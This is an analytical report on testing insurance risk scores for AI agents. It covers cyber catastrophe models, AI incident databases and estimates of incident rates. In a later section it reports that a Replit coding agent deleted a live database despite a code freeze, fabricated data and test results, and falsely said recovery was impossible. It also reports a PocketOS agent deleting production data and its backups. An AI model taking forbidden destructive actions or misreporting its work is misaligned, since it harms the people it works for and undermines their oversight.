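Malavasi and colleagues used scoring rules to test whether the type of cyber event helps to predict its cost. They compared seven ways of sorting events into categories. For each, they fitted a model to five years of Advisen data, predicted the severity of the next year's losses, then moved forward a year and repeated this. They tested the predictions on 1,380 losses over nine years that the models hadn't seen. Every model also included the victim's size, sector and location. The comparison models used either no categories or four categories assigned at random.

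Most of the systems did no better than having no categories at all. One system, based on the type of attack and the importance of the victim's sector, did better in all four versions of the test, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance. When the test gave more weight to large losses, this system wasn't reliably better than random categories.

These results deserve less weight than they seem to because the main score is flawed. To handle infinite averages, the researchers converted each loss into its position within the forecast and calculated the score from that. The formula measures an error, yet the paper says that a higher score is better. Neither reading favors a well-calibrated model. If lower is better, such a model's average of 0.56 is worse than the 0.23 of a model so vague that every loss lands near the middle of its forecast. If higher is better, overconfident models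 score best. The test therefore can't show whether the categories help.

The paper's separate calibration tests, which used the probability integral transform, don't have this problem. They rejected most of the models in every year of new data. Only systems based on an event's impact passed in some years.

Malavasi and colleagues recommend using categories to predict how often events happen but not what they cost. The evidence that categories help predict frequency is also weak. They write that categories made a difference in every case, but their table shows a clear difference from a model without categories in only four of the nine years. And a difference between the two models doesn't show that either predicts better.

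The choice of categories can still have a large effect on prices. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* describes a case study from the same research, which priced cover for a US financial company with $1 billion in revenue. When the categories affected both frequency and severity, the premium varied widely between classification systems, and the researchers had no statistical grounds for preferring any of them. The premium varied much less when the categories affected only frequency. An insurer that sorts AI incidents by type, as CORTEX does, could start with one severity model for all types and add separate ones only when they improve predictions of new losses.

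## Checking catastrophe models against a handful of events

A policy limit caps what an insurer pays one customer, but one faulty software update can produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers estimate such losses with catastrophe models. The first ones covered hurricanes and earthquakes, and several firms now sell cyber versions. These are the closest existing guide to what might happen if a widely used AI model failed, but there have been very few events to test them against.

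### From scenarios to a loss curve

A cyber catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of scenarios, such as a three-day outage at a large cloud provider. The modellers give each scenario a yearly probability and estimate how many companies it would hit and how much each would lose. They also need to know which of the insurer's customers depend on the same technology. Insurers often lack this information, so some models estimate it from market shares and others from outside scans. Two models can therefore disagree about which customers an outage in one Amazon cloud region would affect, as Wilkins points out in *Do Actuaries Dream of Cyber Cats?*

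The software then simulates next year 10,000 or 50,000 times. Most simulated years have no large event. When one or more scenarios do occur, the software applies each policy's deductible and limit and adds up the payments. Sorting the yearly totals by size gives a curve of loss against return period, which is 1 divided by the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. With 50,000 simulated years, the 1-in-200-year loss is the 250th largest. More simulated years make the curve smoother, but they add no evidence that the scenarios or their probabilities are right.

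Wilkins ran hypothetical portfolios of US policies through three commercial models and blended the results. For policies that pay first after a loss, the 1-in-200-year loss was 83% of premiums when customers had revenues of $10 million to $250 million, and 532% when revenues were above $1 billion. The blend picks one model's result at random for each simulated year, so the final curve doesn't show how much the models disagree.

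Shared technology is the main reason cyber losses can pile up. *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, by Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues, estimates that Amazon has 31% of the cloud market and that Windows runs on 72% of desktop computers. By comparison, Florida, the world's largest hurricane risk, accounts for only 10.8% of US homeowners' premiums. The researchers work for CyberCube, which sells a catastrophe model. In that model, spreading customers across technology providers reduces the 1-in-200-year loss by 37%, compared with 2% for spreading them across the world.

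### What twenty quiet years can show

Twenty years without a catastrophe are weak evidence for a model's 1-in-200-year estimate. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time is 90% if the model is right and still 67% if the true rate is 1 in 50. An analyst who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the model's rate a probability of 58%, up from 50%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 50 at 95% confidence would take about 150 years without a catastrophe.

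A catastrophe would be more informative. If at least one occurred in the 20 years, the same analyst's probability that the model's rate is correct should fall to 22%. The model might still be right, because a correct annual estimate of 1 in 200 implies a 10% chance of such a loss in 20 years.

In practice, nobody will observe one model for that long. Vendors release major updates about once a year, and the risk also changes. *Cyber risk within capital models*, a paper by Grewal and Cartagena for the UK's actuarial profession, contrasts cyber attacks with weather, which stays relatively stable from year to year. A record of attacks from 20 years ago would mostly describe methods and software that have since disappeared.

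Smaller events are common enough to test the lower part of the curve. If a model predicts a loss above $500 million in half of all years, the chance of seeing none in five years is 3%. Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index* reported in 2023 that CyberAcuView, which collects data from cyber insurers, had recorded no event of that size since 2019. The market's growth since 2019 weakens this evidence against such a model. Coalition's *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk* cites a 2019 estimate of $2.6 billion in US cyber premiums, so a $500 million event would have equaled 19% of premiums that year. A fair test would first scale each event to the size of the current market.

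### What insurers do instead

Gallagher's *Evaluation of Cyber Models* (2022) separates validating a model from evaluating it. An insurer validates a model by taking it apart to check whether its data, processes and assumptions are correct, and evaluates it by asking whether it is complete enough and suits the insurer's own customers. Gallagher, a broker that helps insurers with evaluation, considers validation out of reach for most of them and probably a waste of money. Cyber models depend heavily on expert judgement, and a second expert's opinion isn't an objective check on the first. There is no neutral source of data comparable to the US Geological Survey's on earthquakes.

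This argument is convincing for the probabilities of extreme events but goes too far when applied to the rest of the model. Anyone with access to the software can check whether it applies policy terms correctly, and such checks have found errors. Gallagher lists models that effectively ignored waiting periods (the hours an outage must last before cover for lost business begins) and others that counted the same revenue more than once when several providers failed. The vendors have since fixed these errors.

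Insurers also change the inputs to see how much the results change. Gallagher ran an example portfolio through five models, then removed the companies' names, hid their industries or placed them all in the United States. Coalition reports that some models' results changed by between −55% and +35%. Insurers can use such a test to decide which data to collect, but not to tell which result is right. Gallagher adds that some models use outside security ratings, which can change several times a year without notice. Two runs on identical customers can therefore give different loss estimates, and any error in the ratings carries over into the catastrophe estimate.

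When a probability comes from expert judgement, Grewal and Cartagena recommend checking how the experts reached it and who reviewed it. They also recommend stress scenarios, in which the insurer assumes an event and calculates the loss. A reverse stress test starts from the insurer's own failure and looks for events that could cause it. One of their examples is a ransomware attack that stops an insurer from paying claims during a major natural catastrophe. These exercises can uncover risks that the model leaves out, but they can't establish how likely those risks are. The actuaries acknowledge that giving a scenario a return period is particularly difficult.

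Insurers can also compare rival models. Coalition, an insurer with its own model, describes a 2023 study in which the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran three leading models on the same portfolio, built to resemble the world's cyber policies. Their estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, or 111% to 239% of yearly premiums. At 1 in 50 years, the highest and lowest estimates were about $19 billion apart, a slightly wider gap than at 1 in 200, even though the losses were smaller. With differences this large, at least one model must be badly wrong. Close agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because modellers may rely on similar experts and the same market shares.

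### NotPetya

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disrupted ports, law firms and factories. About a month later, Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017) reported that the modelling firm Cyence put the economic cost at $850 million, compared with $8 billion for the WannaCry ransomware attack in May. The usual estimate for NotPetya later became about $10 billion. By that figure, Cyence's estimate was almost 12 times too low and wrongly ranked NotPetya as less costly than WannaCry.

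The amount insurers paid is harder to establish. Laux and Bole, in *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, describe $10 billion as the total insurance impact. They have probably mislabelled the economic damage, since they also write that the impact on cyber insurers was limited. According to Coalition, the insured losses came from property policies with very high limits, not from cyber policies. An insurer's model of its cyber policies could therefore correctly predict a small loss from NotPetya while its property department paid large claims under silent coverage.

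Grewal and Cartagena suggest running NotPetya through a model to see whether the loss looks reasonable. This can expose a model that gives absurd results, but it is rarely a true backtest. Gallagher calls NotPetya the decade's only notable event for calibrating the extreme end of these models, so modellers have probably already used it for that purpose.

Laux and Bole, who work for CyberCube, also describe how the company validates its own model. CyberCube checks new events against its catalogue as they happen, and over six years it documented more than 100 that could have become catastrophes. Seven caused noticeable losses for cyber insurers, and only NotPetya cost them 10% or more of premiums. One large event in six years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 240 years to nearly one a year. Laux and Bole don't compare the counts with predictions the model made beforehand.

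They argue instead that NotPetya could have been much worse, for example if it had used a flaw with no available fix or hit more heavily insured US companies. That is plausible, and imagining such changes is a good way to write new scenarios. But it is weak evidence for a model, because almost any small loss can support a prediction of large ones if the analyst may change what happened.

### The CrowdStrike outage

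On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. Modellers had built their catastrophe models before this outage, so it was a fairer test of them than NotPetya.

The catalogues failed the first part of the test. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) says that some vendors modelled only malicious events, and that the accidental scenarios in other catalogues weren't directly comparable to the CrowdStrike event. Better-established models have had similar gaps. Gallagher notes that hurricane models didn't capture the levee breach during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

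Guy Carpenter's analysts took the closest scenarios and changed the number of affected companies and the length of the outage to match what they had seen. They also removed costs that arise only in an attack, such as ransom payments. Their estimate therefore tests whether a modeller can estimate the losses from an event that has already happened, not whether the model had predicted it.

Other estimates appeared within two weeks. Carrier Management (2024) reported one from Coalition, CyberCube announced its own, and the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes one from the insurer Parametrix.

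| Estimate by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | $270–960 million | Losses according to its cyber model |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million–$1 billion | Insured losses |
| CyberCube | $400 million–$1.5 billion | Insured losses under stand-alone cyber policies |
| Parametrix | $540 million–$1.08 billion | Insured losses of Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1–3 billion | All economic losses |

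The estimates of insured losses overlap, but the estimates of economic losses contradict each other. Parametrix put direct losses at $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone, well above Cyence's range for everyone. According to Gorelick (2024), Delta Air Lines told CNBC that it had lost $500 million, which would be half the low end of Cyence's range. Similar estimates of insured losses can thus result from very different estimates of the total damage and of how much of it insurance covers.

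The insured loss also depended heavily on how long the outage lasted. According to Guy Carpenter, many companies could recover before the end of their waiting periods, which are typically 4 to 12 hours. Suppose the retailer loses $10,000 for every hour its systems are down, and its policy pays only for hours after the eighth. A 7-hour outage costs the insurer nothing, but a model that overestimates its length by five hours would predict an insured loss of $40,000.

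The final total that insurers paid does not appear to be public. Property Claim Services, which compiles estimates of industry losses, designated the outage a cyber catastrophe, meaning an insured loss of at least $250 million. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US for *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* that the financial impact had been negligible. This suggests that the highest estimates were too high, but in a market with about $15 billion in premiums, some insurers might call even a $1 billion loss manageable.

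PERILS and CyberAcuView publish an industry loss index for US cyber events above $500 million and update each estimate for up to three years. The index might have settled the matter, but it covered only malicious events until 1 October 2024. PERILS (2024) announced the change about two months after the outage.

Even an exact total would test only the lower part of the loss curve. CyberCube placed the outage between a 1-in-2-year and a 1-in-6-year loss. Its highest loss estimate, $1.5 billion, is less than a tenth of the lowest 1-in-200-year loss in the comparison of three models. Guy Carpenter counts the outage among five mid-sized events in just over a year, and says they could together cost insurers over 10% of a year's premiums. If vendors published their predictions for events of this size in advance, outsiders could start to check them within a few years.

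### Reactors and banks

Nuclear insurers also had very few accidents to learn from, yet their estimate of about one accident in 400 reactor-years proved far more accurate than the government's estimate of one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues credit much of this to the insurers' site inspections and engineering staff.

Experience could show fairly quickly which of these two estimates is closer, because reactors mostly fail separately. If 60 reactors run for 20 years (1,200 reactor-years), the chance of no serious accident is 5% at the insurers' rate and 94% at the government's. Cyber insurers can't test their estimates this quickly, because a catastrophe hits much of their market at once.

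The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, used to let large banks use their own models to estimate 1-in-1,000-year losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems. In its 2017 reforms, it replaced these models with a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses. The committee had found the models too complex, and banks' methods differed so much that their results weren't comparable. The formula makes results comparable, but it isn't necessarily better at predicting an extreme loss.

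### When many agents share a model

AI agents look more like the cyber market than reactors because over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, which Trout and colleagues name as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later. A similar change that made agents too willing to grant refunds could affect the retailer and thousands of other shops in the same week.

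Shared failures can also make a good score look bad. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents that use the same model. Each agent has a 1% chance per year of a claim caused by its own set-up, and a defect in the model has a 1% chance per year of causing a claim for all of them. A perfectly calibrated score gives each agent a claim probability of about 2%, or 20 claims a year on average, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer will see only about 10.

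An analyst who assumed that claims were independent would expect 10 or fewer in only about one year in 100, and would probably conclude that the score was double what it should be. If the insurer then halved its prices, it would collect nothing towards the year in which all 1,000 customers claim. There is an 82% chance that no such year occurs in a 20-year period, so the mistake could last a long time. To avoid it, the insurer needs separate predictions for claims caused by a customer's own set-up and claims with a shared cause.

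A customer's own safeguards may also matter much less in a shared failure. In CyberCube's model, moving every customer from basic to advanced security cuts the 1-in-200-year loss from widespread ransomware by 80%, but the loss from widespread outages by only 22%. These figures reflect a vendor's assumptions, not measured losses. If they are roughly right, a score that ranks customers well in ordinary years could rank them poorly in a catastrophe.

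Trout and colleagues point out that providers run several families of models, and that most developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps in an outage, which customers notice at once, but it does little when a model keeps working and approves bad refunds, because nothing prompts the retailer to switch. If the retailer does switch, its agent will run on a model that the original tests may not have covered.

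Some causes of loss would affect all the providers at once. A court ruling could make companies liable for a whole class of agent mistakes, or a malicious instruction could spread from one agent to another. So far, researchers have demonstrated attacks that spread this way only as proofs of concept, and none has caused a major loss. Companies also replace AI software quickly, which lowers the risk because old flaws have less time to accumulate.

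For now, insurers limit their exposure by excluding failures at model providers and by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. These terms also keep most shared failures out of the claims data, so insurers will learn little about them even from years of claims.

An insurer could still test its record of what its customers' agents depend on. It would note each customer's model provider, model version and backup, and predict which agents would stop working if a given provider went down. After the next short outage, it could compare its prediction with the agents that stopped. This wouldn't reveal the probability or cost of a hidden defect, but the insurer might not have to wait long for a result, because model providers have yet to match the reliability of the large cloud companies, according to Trout and colleagues.

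## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

Until insurers have more claims involving AI agents, the most accessible record of harm is a handful of public incident databases. They contain thousands of events, including several in which an agent destroyed a user's data. But most entries come from news stories, which journalists don't choose to be representative of failures. The databases can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, and they rarely show what it costs.

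### How an event gets in

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors check that each one describes a specific event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so what a small group reads strongly influences what the database records.

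The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) takes groups of articles about the same event from a news service and uses language models to sort the events into incidents, hazards and other classes, such as beneficial uses. The OECD publishes the models' written reasons for each decision. This automated method finds far more events, but some of them harmed nobody. For example, one entry from September 2026 describes a study of simulated agents that developed their own shorthand.

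The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also covers simpler automated systems. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses the AIID's reports rather than collecting its own. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads these reports and rates each incident on 13 types of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

| Collection | Who or what selects events | Size |
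|---|---|---|
| AIID | Contributors and editors | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 |
| AIAAIC | The project's own team, from public sources | More than 2,000 incidents |
| MIT tracker | No selection of its own | The AIID's incidents |

The OECD (2025) keeps updating the monitor's website, which listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards by September 2026. By then, entries in the AI Incident Database were numbered up to 1697, which describes a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

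Adding these totals together would count some events more than once, because the collections draw on many of the same news stories. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor without removing events that appeared in more than one collection, so its 9,705 entries cover a smaller, unknown number of events. The definitions also differ, since the AIID counts near misses as incidents while the OECD calls them hazards.

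None of the collections was built for pricing insurance. Users of the OECD monitor can filter entries by industry, type of harm, business function and the system's level of autonomy, but not by the amount lost. AIAAIC's entries name the system's developer, deployer and purpose. The MIT ratings seem closer to what an insurer needs, but a rating of "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a company loses $2 million and keeps the amount secret, the incident may therefore get the same financial rating as one that cost nothing.

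### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass to become a database entry. Suppose the retailer's chatbot wrongly promises a customer a free replacement for a $120 coat, while each month an internal agent pays one $3,000 supplier invoice twice.

| Filter | The chatbot's false promise | The accounting agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | The shop refuses to replace the coat | Nobody compares payments with deliveries |
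| Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure | The promise is in the chat window | A manager would probably blame a clerk or the supplier |
| Recording: evidence survives | The customer takes a screenshot | The accounts show a correction but no cause |
| Disclosure: the evidence reaches someone who reports it | She posts it online and a journalist writes about it | The finance team has no reason to tell outsiders |
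| Capture: the database picks up the report | A contributor submits the article | There is no article to submit |
| Scope: the event fits the database's definition | It qualifies | It would have qualified |

After 14 months, the accounting agent has overpaid by $42,000, which is 350 times the price of the coat. The database includes the coat incident but not the accounting error. Failing one filter is enough to exclude an incident, and in this example the accounting error fails five.

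Small differences at each filter also multiply. If an accounting agent's errors are half as likely as a chatbot's to pass each of the six filters, the database will record one accounting error for every 64 chatbot errors, even if both agents fail equally often.

### Which failures get noticed

Mengesha and colleagues name six biases that act at these filters. They concern visibility, detection, the incentive to disclose, media interest, geography and language, and the victim's voice. The quality of the evidence for them varies a good deal.

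Visibility and detection are hard to separate, because an event inside a company may be both hidden from outsiders and unnoticed by staff. A survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives some idea of how many incidents stay inside companies. Of the organisations surveyed, 8% reported AI incidents in 2025, and the ranges they gave imply an average of at least 3.4 incidents each. About 1,350 organisations like those surveyed would therefore have had as many incidents as the 362 that the AIID recorded worldwide for that year. Some of the incidents in the survey may have been too minor for any database, but the survey can't include failures that nobody in the company noticed, and 5% of respondents didn't know whether they had had any incidents.

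Self-driving cars allow a more direct check, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's records. The AIID recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, and allowing for late press coverage raised it to no more than 0.199. The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

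The comparison isn't entirely fair to the AIID, whose series also includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas with a human driver in charge. But self-driving cars are among the most visible AI systems because they crash on public streets. Agents that work inside a company's accounts or code are probably even harder for journalists to follow.

Companies also have little incentive to disclose failures that nobody outside has noticed. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving agents at OpenAI and other AI companies. Most had caused no known real-world harm, so many would count as near misses. The AIID accepts near misses, but its numbering hadn't reached 1,700.

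Media interest depends on how good a story an incident makes. The AIID has 29 reports about a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017, but only one about Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, reportedly deleting a user's files in 2025. An insurer would learn much more from the file deletion.

The *AI Index* describes the AIID's coverage as skewed towards English-language media and prominent incidents. Collecting articles in more languages helps, but errors in processing them can bring part of the bias back. When Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract companies' responses from articles, its errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

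The evidence on how victims' ability to draw attention affects what gets recorded consists mostly of examples. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. The harm is real but spread thinly across many people, no victim can afford to pursue it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem. By contrast, an entrepreneur with a large online following can get international news coverage for a bad experience with a coding agent.

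These biases distort comparisons between types of agent as well as totals. Customers who see an agent fail may complain, while employees who see a back-office agent fail may prefer to keep quiet. A score that rated customer-facing agents as riskier would therefore agree with the database even if those agents were safer. CORTEX has this problem because it bases its likelihood ratings on AIID counts, so a type of weakness can get a high rating simply because its failures are newsworthy.

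### 149, 233 and 362

Yearly incident counts have risen quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) takes three of them from successive editions of the *AI Index*, which uses the AIID's data.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | – |
| 2024 | 233 | +56% |
| 2025 | 362 | +55% |

The number of recorded incidents rose 2.4-fold from 2023 to 2025. If AI use and the share of incidents reported both stayed the same, the rate of incidents per use also rose 2.4-fold. If use tripled and the share reported stayed the same, the rate fell by 19%. If people also became twice as likely to report an incident, the rate fell by about 60%. All three explanations fit the counts, so an analyst needs data on use and reporting to choose among them.

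Press coverage of AI has grown as well. The OECD's monitor recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The apparent trend therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst uses the count or the share. The falling share doesn't prove that AI has become safer, because AI news also includes stories about product launches and share prices.

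The count for a past year can change because editors keep adding events to earlier years. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found 346 incidents for 2025 in the AIID, 16 fewer than the *AI Index* counted. Abraham and colleagues found that events involving self-driving cars were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), the median delay since 2021 was one day. A count taken soon after the end of a year may therefore be nearly complete for deepfakes but far too low for self-driving cars.

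The pace of new entries also depends on how much work contributors and editors do. The AIID added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Both counts use the date the AIID added an incident, not the date it happened.

### One event, several entries

Duplicates are a particular problem for the OECD monitor, which groups articles within a moving window of four days. If a newspaper covers a failure and a magazine analyses it two weeks later, the software may record it as two events.

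Duplicates and articles about general patterns can greatly inflate both incident counts and their apparent growth. Mengesha and colleagues searched US entries in the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

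The AIID had only 12 matches for 2025. Six were individual cases, three reported safety tests, and three were articles about many events. The researchers also used software to estimate how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The estimated total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from two of the articles about many events, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

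Merging can also make a database undercount events. The AIID groups a "variant", an event with the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, under the first reported incident. This keeps the database tidy, but an insurer wants to count every repeat. If the same agent makes the same refund error at 300 shops, the database may have one incident number for all of them.

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) link reports of the same incident by hand, which takes judgement because the reports can differ. When a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline said that 54 workers had been treated and another that 24 had gone to hospital. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents to test software that could help editors link reports. Giving the software the full text as well as the headline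 improved its rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. But it only ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a report, so an editor still has to decide whether the report describes a new incident.

Language models now do much of the classification, but checks of their work are still limited. MIT reports that its model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is reassuring only if the experts agree often, and the project's description doesn't give their rate of agreement. Mengesha and colleagues found that their model's decisions fell within the range of disagreement among human assessors, but they tested only two questions and call the result a sanity check.

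Popchanovska and colleagues used a second language model to compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles, and it rated 86.7% of the statements faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification or the name of the person making the claim. These omissions matter because many database entries are allegations, and dropping a word like "reportedly" can make an unproven accusation look like an established fact.

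*AI Hacking Incidents*, a tracker of cyberattacks that involved AI, handles uncertain cases better because it grades the evidence for each attack. Of 289 attacks, it lists 146 as confirmed, 110 as strongly supported and 33 as suspected. Only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. With the grades, an analyst can repeat a calculation without the weakest cases, which is much harder when every entry has the same status.

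### The deleted database at Replit

Relatively few incident records concern agents that take actions. Cybernews classified 179 of its 346 incidents for 2025 as deepfakes, which leaves at most 167 for agents, cars, chatbots and everything else. Deepfakes do damage, but records of them barely help predict whether the retailer's refund agent will overpay customers.

One of the best-known records of an AI agent incident is *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. The agent reportedly deleted the live database anyway, produced fake data and test results, and wrongly told him that the deletion couldn't be reversed. Fortune (2025) reports that the incident affected more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190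 companies.

The event passed all six filters easily. Lemkin was watching the agent, saw that the data was gone, and described what happened in a series of social media posts. Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed the deletion, as Hackread's *Replit AI Agent Deletes SaaStr Network Data Without Permission* reports. The AIID links to five news articles about it.

A validator who wanted to use the record to test a risk score would find the following.

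| What the validator needs | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Type of failure | Forbidden deletion, fabricated data and a false statement about recovery |
| System | Replit's agent, with no model or version |
| Safeguards | Instructions not to make changes, but no list of the agent's permissions |
| Exposure | Nothing about how many tasks Replit's agents had completed |
| Loss | "Significant data loss", with no amount in money |
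| Score before the event | None |

An incident record can be used to test a risk score only if the score was assigned before the event. Estimating how often an incident such as a deletion occurs also requires exposure data, meaning the number of tasks performed. Without that number, the rate could be one in a thousand tasks or one in a billion.

The severity is uncertain too. According to the AIID, the agent's false statement delayed recovery, which implies that some recovery was possible. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent. Xu and colleagues' trace score depends heavily on whether an action can be undone, so two analysts who read different databases could rate the same deletion very differently.

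The cause is equally unclear. The record's machine-made label, "lack of capability or robustness", would fit many failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into the system's design, the context it works in, and errors in how the agent observes, understands and decides. The Replit agent might have lost the instruction about the freeze because of a fault in the surrounding software. It might have had access to a live database that it didn't need. Or it might have seen the instruction and misunderstood it. Each explanation would require a different change to a risk score.

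To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues would want the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of its tools. They note that public databases usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the material may be sensitive. They recommend that developers and deployers keep it and give it to investigators on request. The same logs could also give validators the missing exposure data, if companies keep them for uneventful tasks too.

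A more recent record, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is slightly more useful because it names the coding tool, Cursor, and the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gives the length of the outage as 30 hours. At $10,000 an hour, a similar outage would cost the retailer $300,000, of which a policy with an eight-hour waiting period would cover $220,000. But the record doesn't include PocketOS's own hourly loss, so the same calculation can't be done for PocketOS.

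### Finding what a score leaves out

An analyst can use the databases as a checklist, going through the recorded failures and checking whether each would have raised the risk score. If one would not have, the score may need another component, or the pre-release tests may need another task. Missing denominators and duplicate entries matter much less for this use, because a single well-documented record is enough to show that a failure can happen.

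A score that rates each action by whether it reads, changes, pays or deletes something could miss part of the harm in the Replit case. It would rate the deletion as high risk, but it might give no weight to the agent's false statement that recovery was impossible, because the statement changed no data. That statement reportedly delayed the recovery, which could have increased the loss. A tester could check for such false statements by deleting a recoverable file and asking the agent whether it can be restored.

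The retailer can use the checklist to add tests, but not to decide which ones to remove. It should keep testing for double payments even if no database lists them, because a failure of that kind would probably never reach a database.

The agent at PocketOS deleted the backups as well as the data, so a company that keeps backups may still be unable to restore what an agent deletes. Before giving a company a lower risk score for keeping backups, an underwriter should ask whether the agent has permission to delete them. A tester can check the answer on a copy of the system.

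## Turning incident counts into rates

To check a predicted incident rate, an analyst has to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Public databases contain only some incidents and no measure of use, so the analyst has to estimate the missing incidents and the amount of use from other data or assumptions. The resulting rates can support some rankings of deployments but are too uncertain to show whether a score predicts the right level of risk.

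### An 80% fall in incidents per use

Trout and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to calculate incident rates for generative AI, covering 2023 to 2025. They wanted a figure like road deaths per mile driven, but no source counts both incidents and use, so they built an index of each from public data.

The incident index averages four series: relevant incidents in the AIID, lawsuits over generative AI, and two series from the safety reports of OpenAI and Anthropic, which include content that OpenAI removed and accounts that Anthropic banned. The usage index averages five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed (the words and word fragments that models read and write), and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice because the other four mostly measure consumer use.

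Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. The researchers repeated the calculation leaving out each of the nine series in turn, and then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants. The exception left out the AIID and the lawsuits, so its incident index relied on the two companies' reports, which contain very little data for 2023. That index reached 145.8.

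Agreement among 44 variants is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they share most of their data and leaving out one series can't reveal an error that affects every series. The published figures also can't come from the simple averages the appendix describes. If four series average 3.77, they add up to 15.1, and no three of them can average more than about 5.0, yet the index without the AIID is 5.94. The usage index has the same problem, probably because of how the calculation handled series with no 2023 figure.

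The exact size of the fall therefore deserves little weight, but simpler comparisons support its direction. Incidents in the AIID roughly doubled over the period and lawsuits roughly tripled, while companies' spending on access to models grew 25-fold.

### Blocked content and falling coverage

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incident index also combines harm that happened, harm that someone alleged in court and content that a company blocked before it could do any harm. A count of blocked content can change because the company changes a rule. In 2024, for example, OpenAI ended a feature that made shared chats searchable, and it removed the links in bulk. These removals made up over 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative that year, and the researchers sensibly left them out.

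They argue that counting prevented harm inflates the incident index and so makes the estimated fall conservative. This is true only if prevented harm makes up a growing share of the count, because dividing each series by its 2023 value removes any constant inflation.

Only one comparison takes incidents and use from the same provider. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell 12.5%. By contrast, the combined indices imply an average fall of 56% a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI got better at finding violations, which could hide a larger improvement. Part of the 56% fall may also come from mismatched data, such as dividing incidents that mostly involve consumers by business spending.

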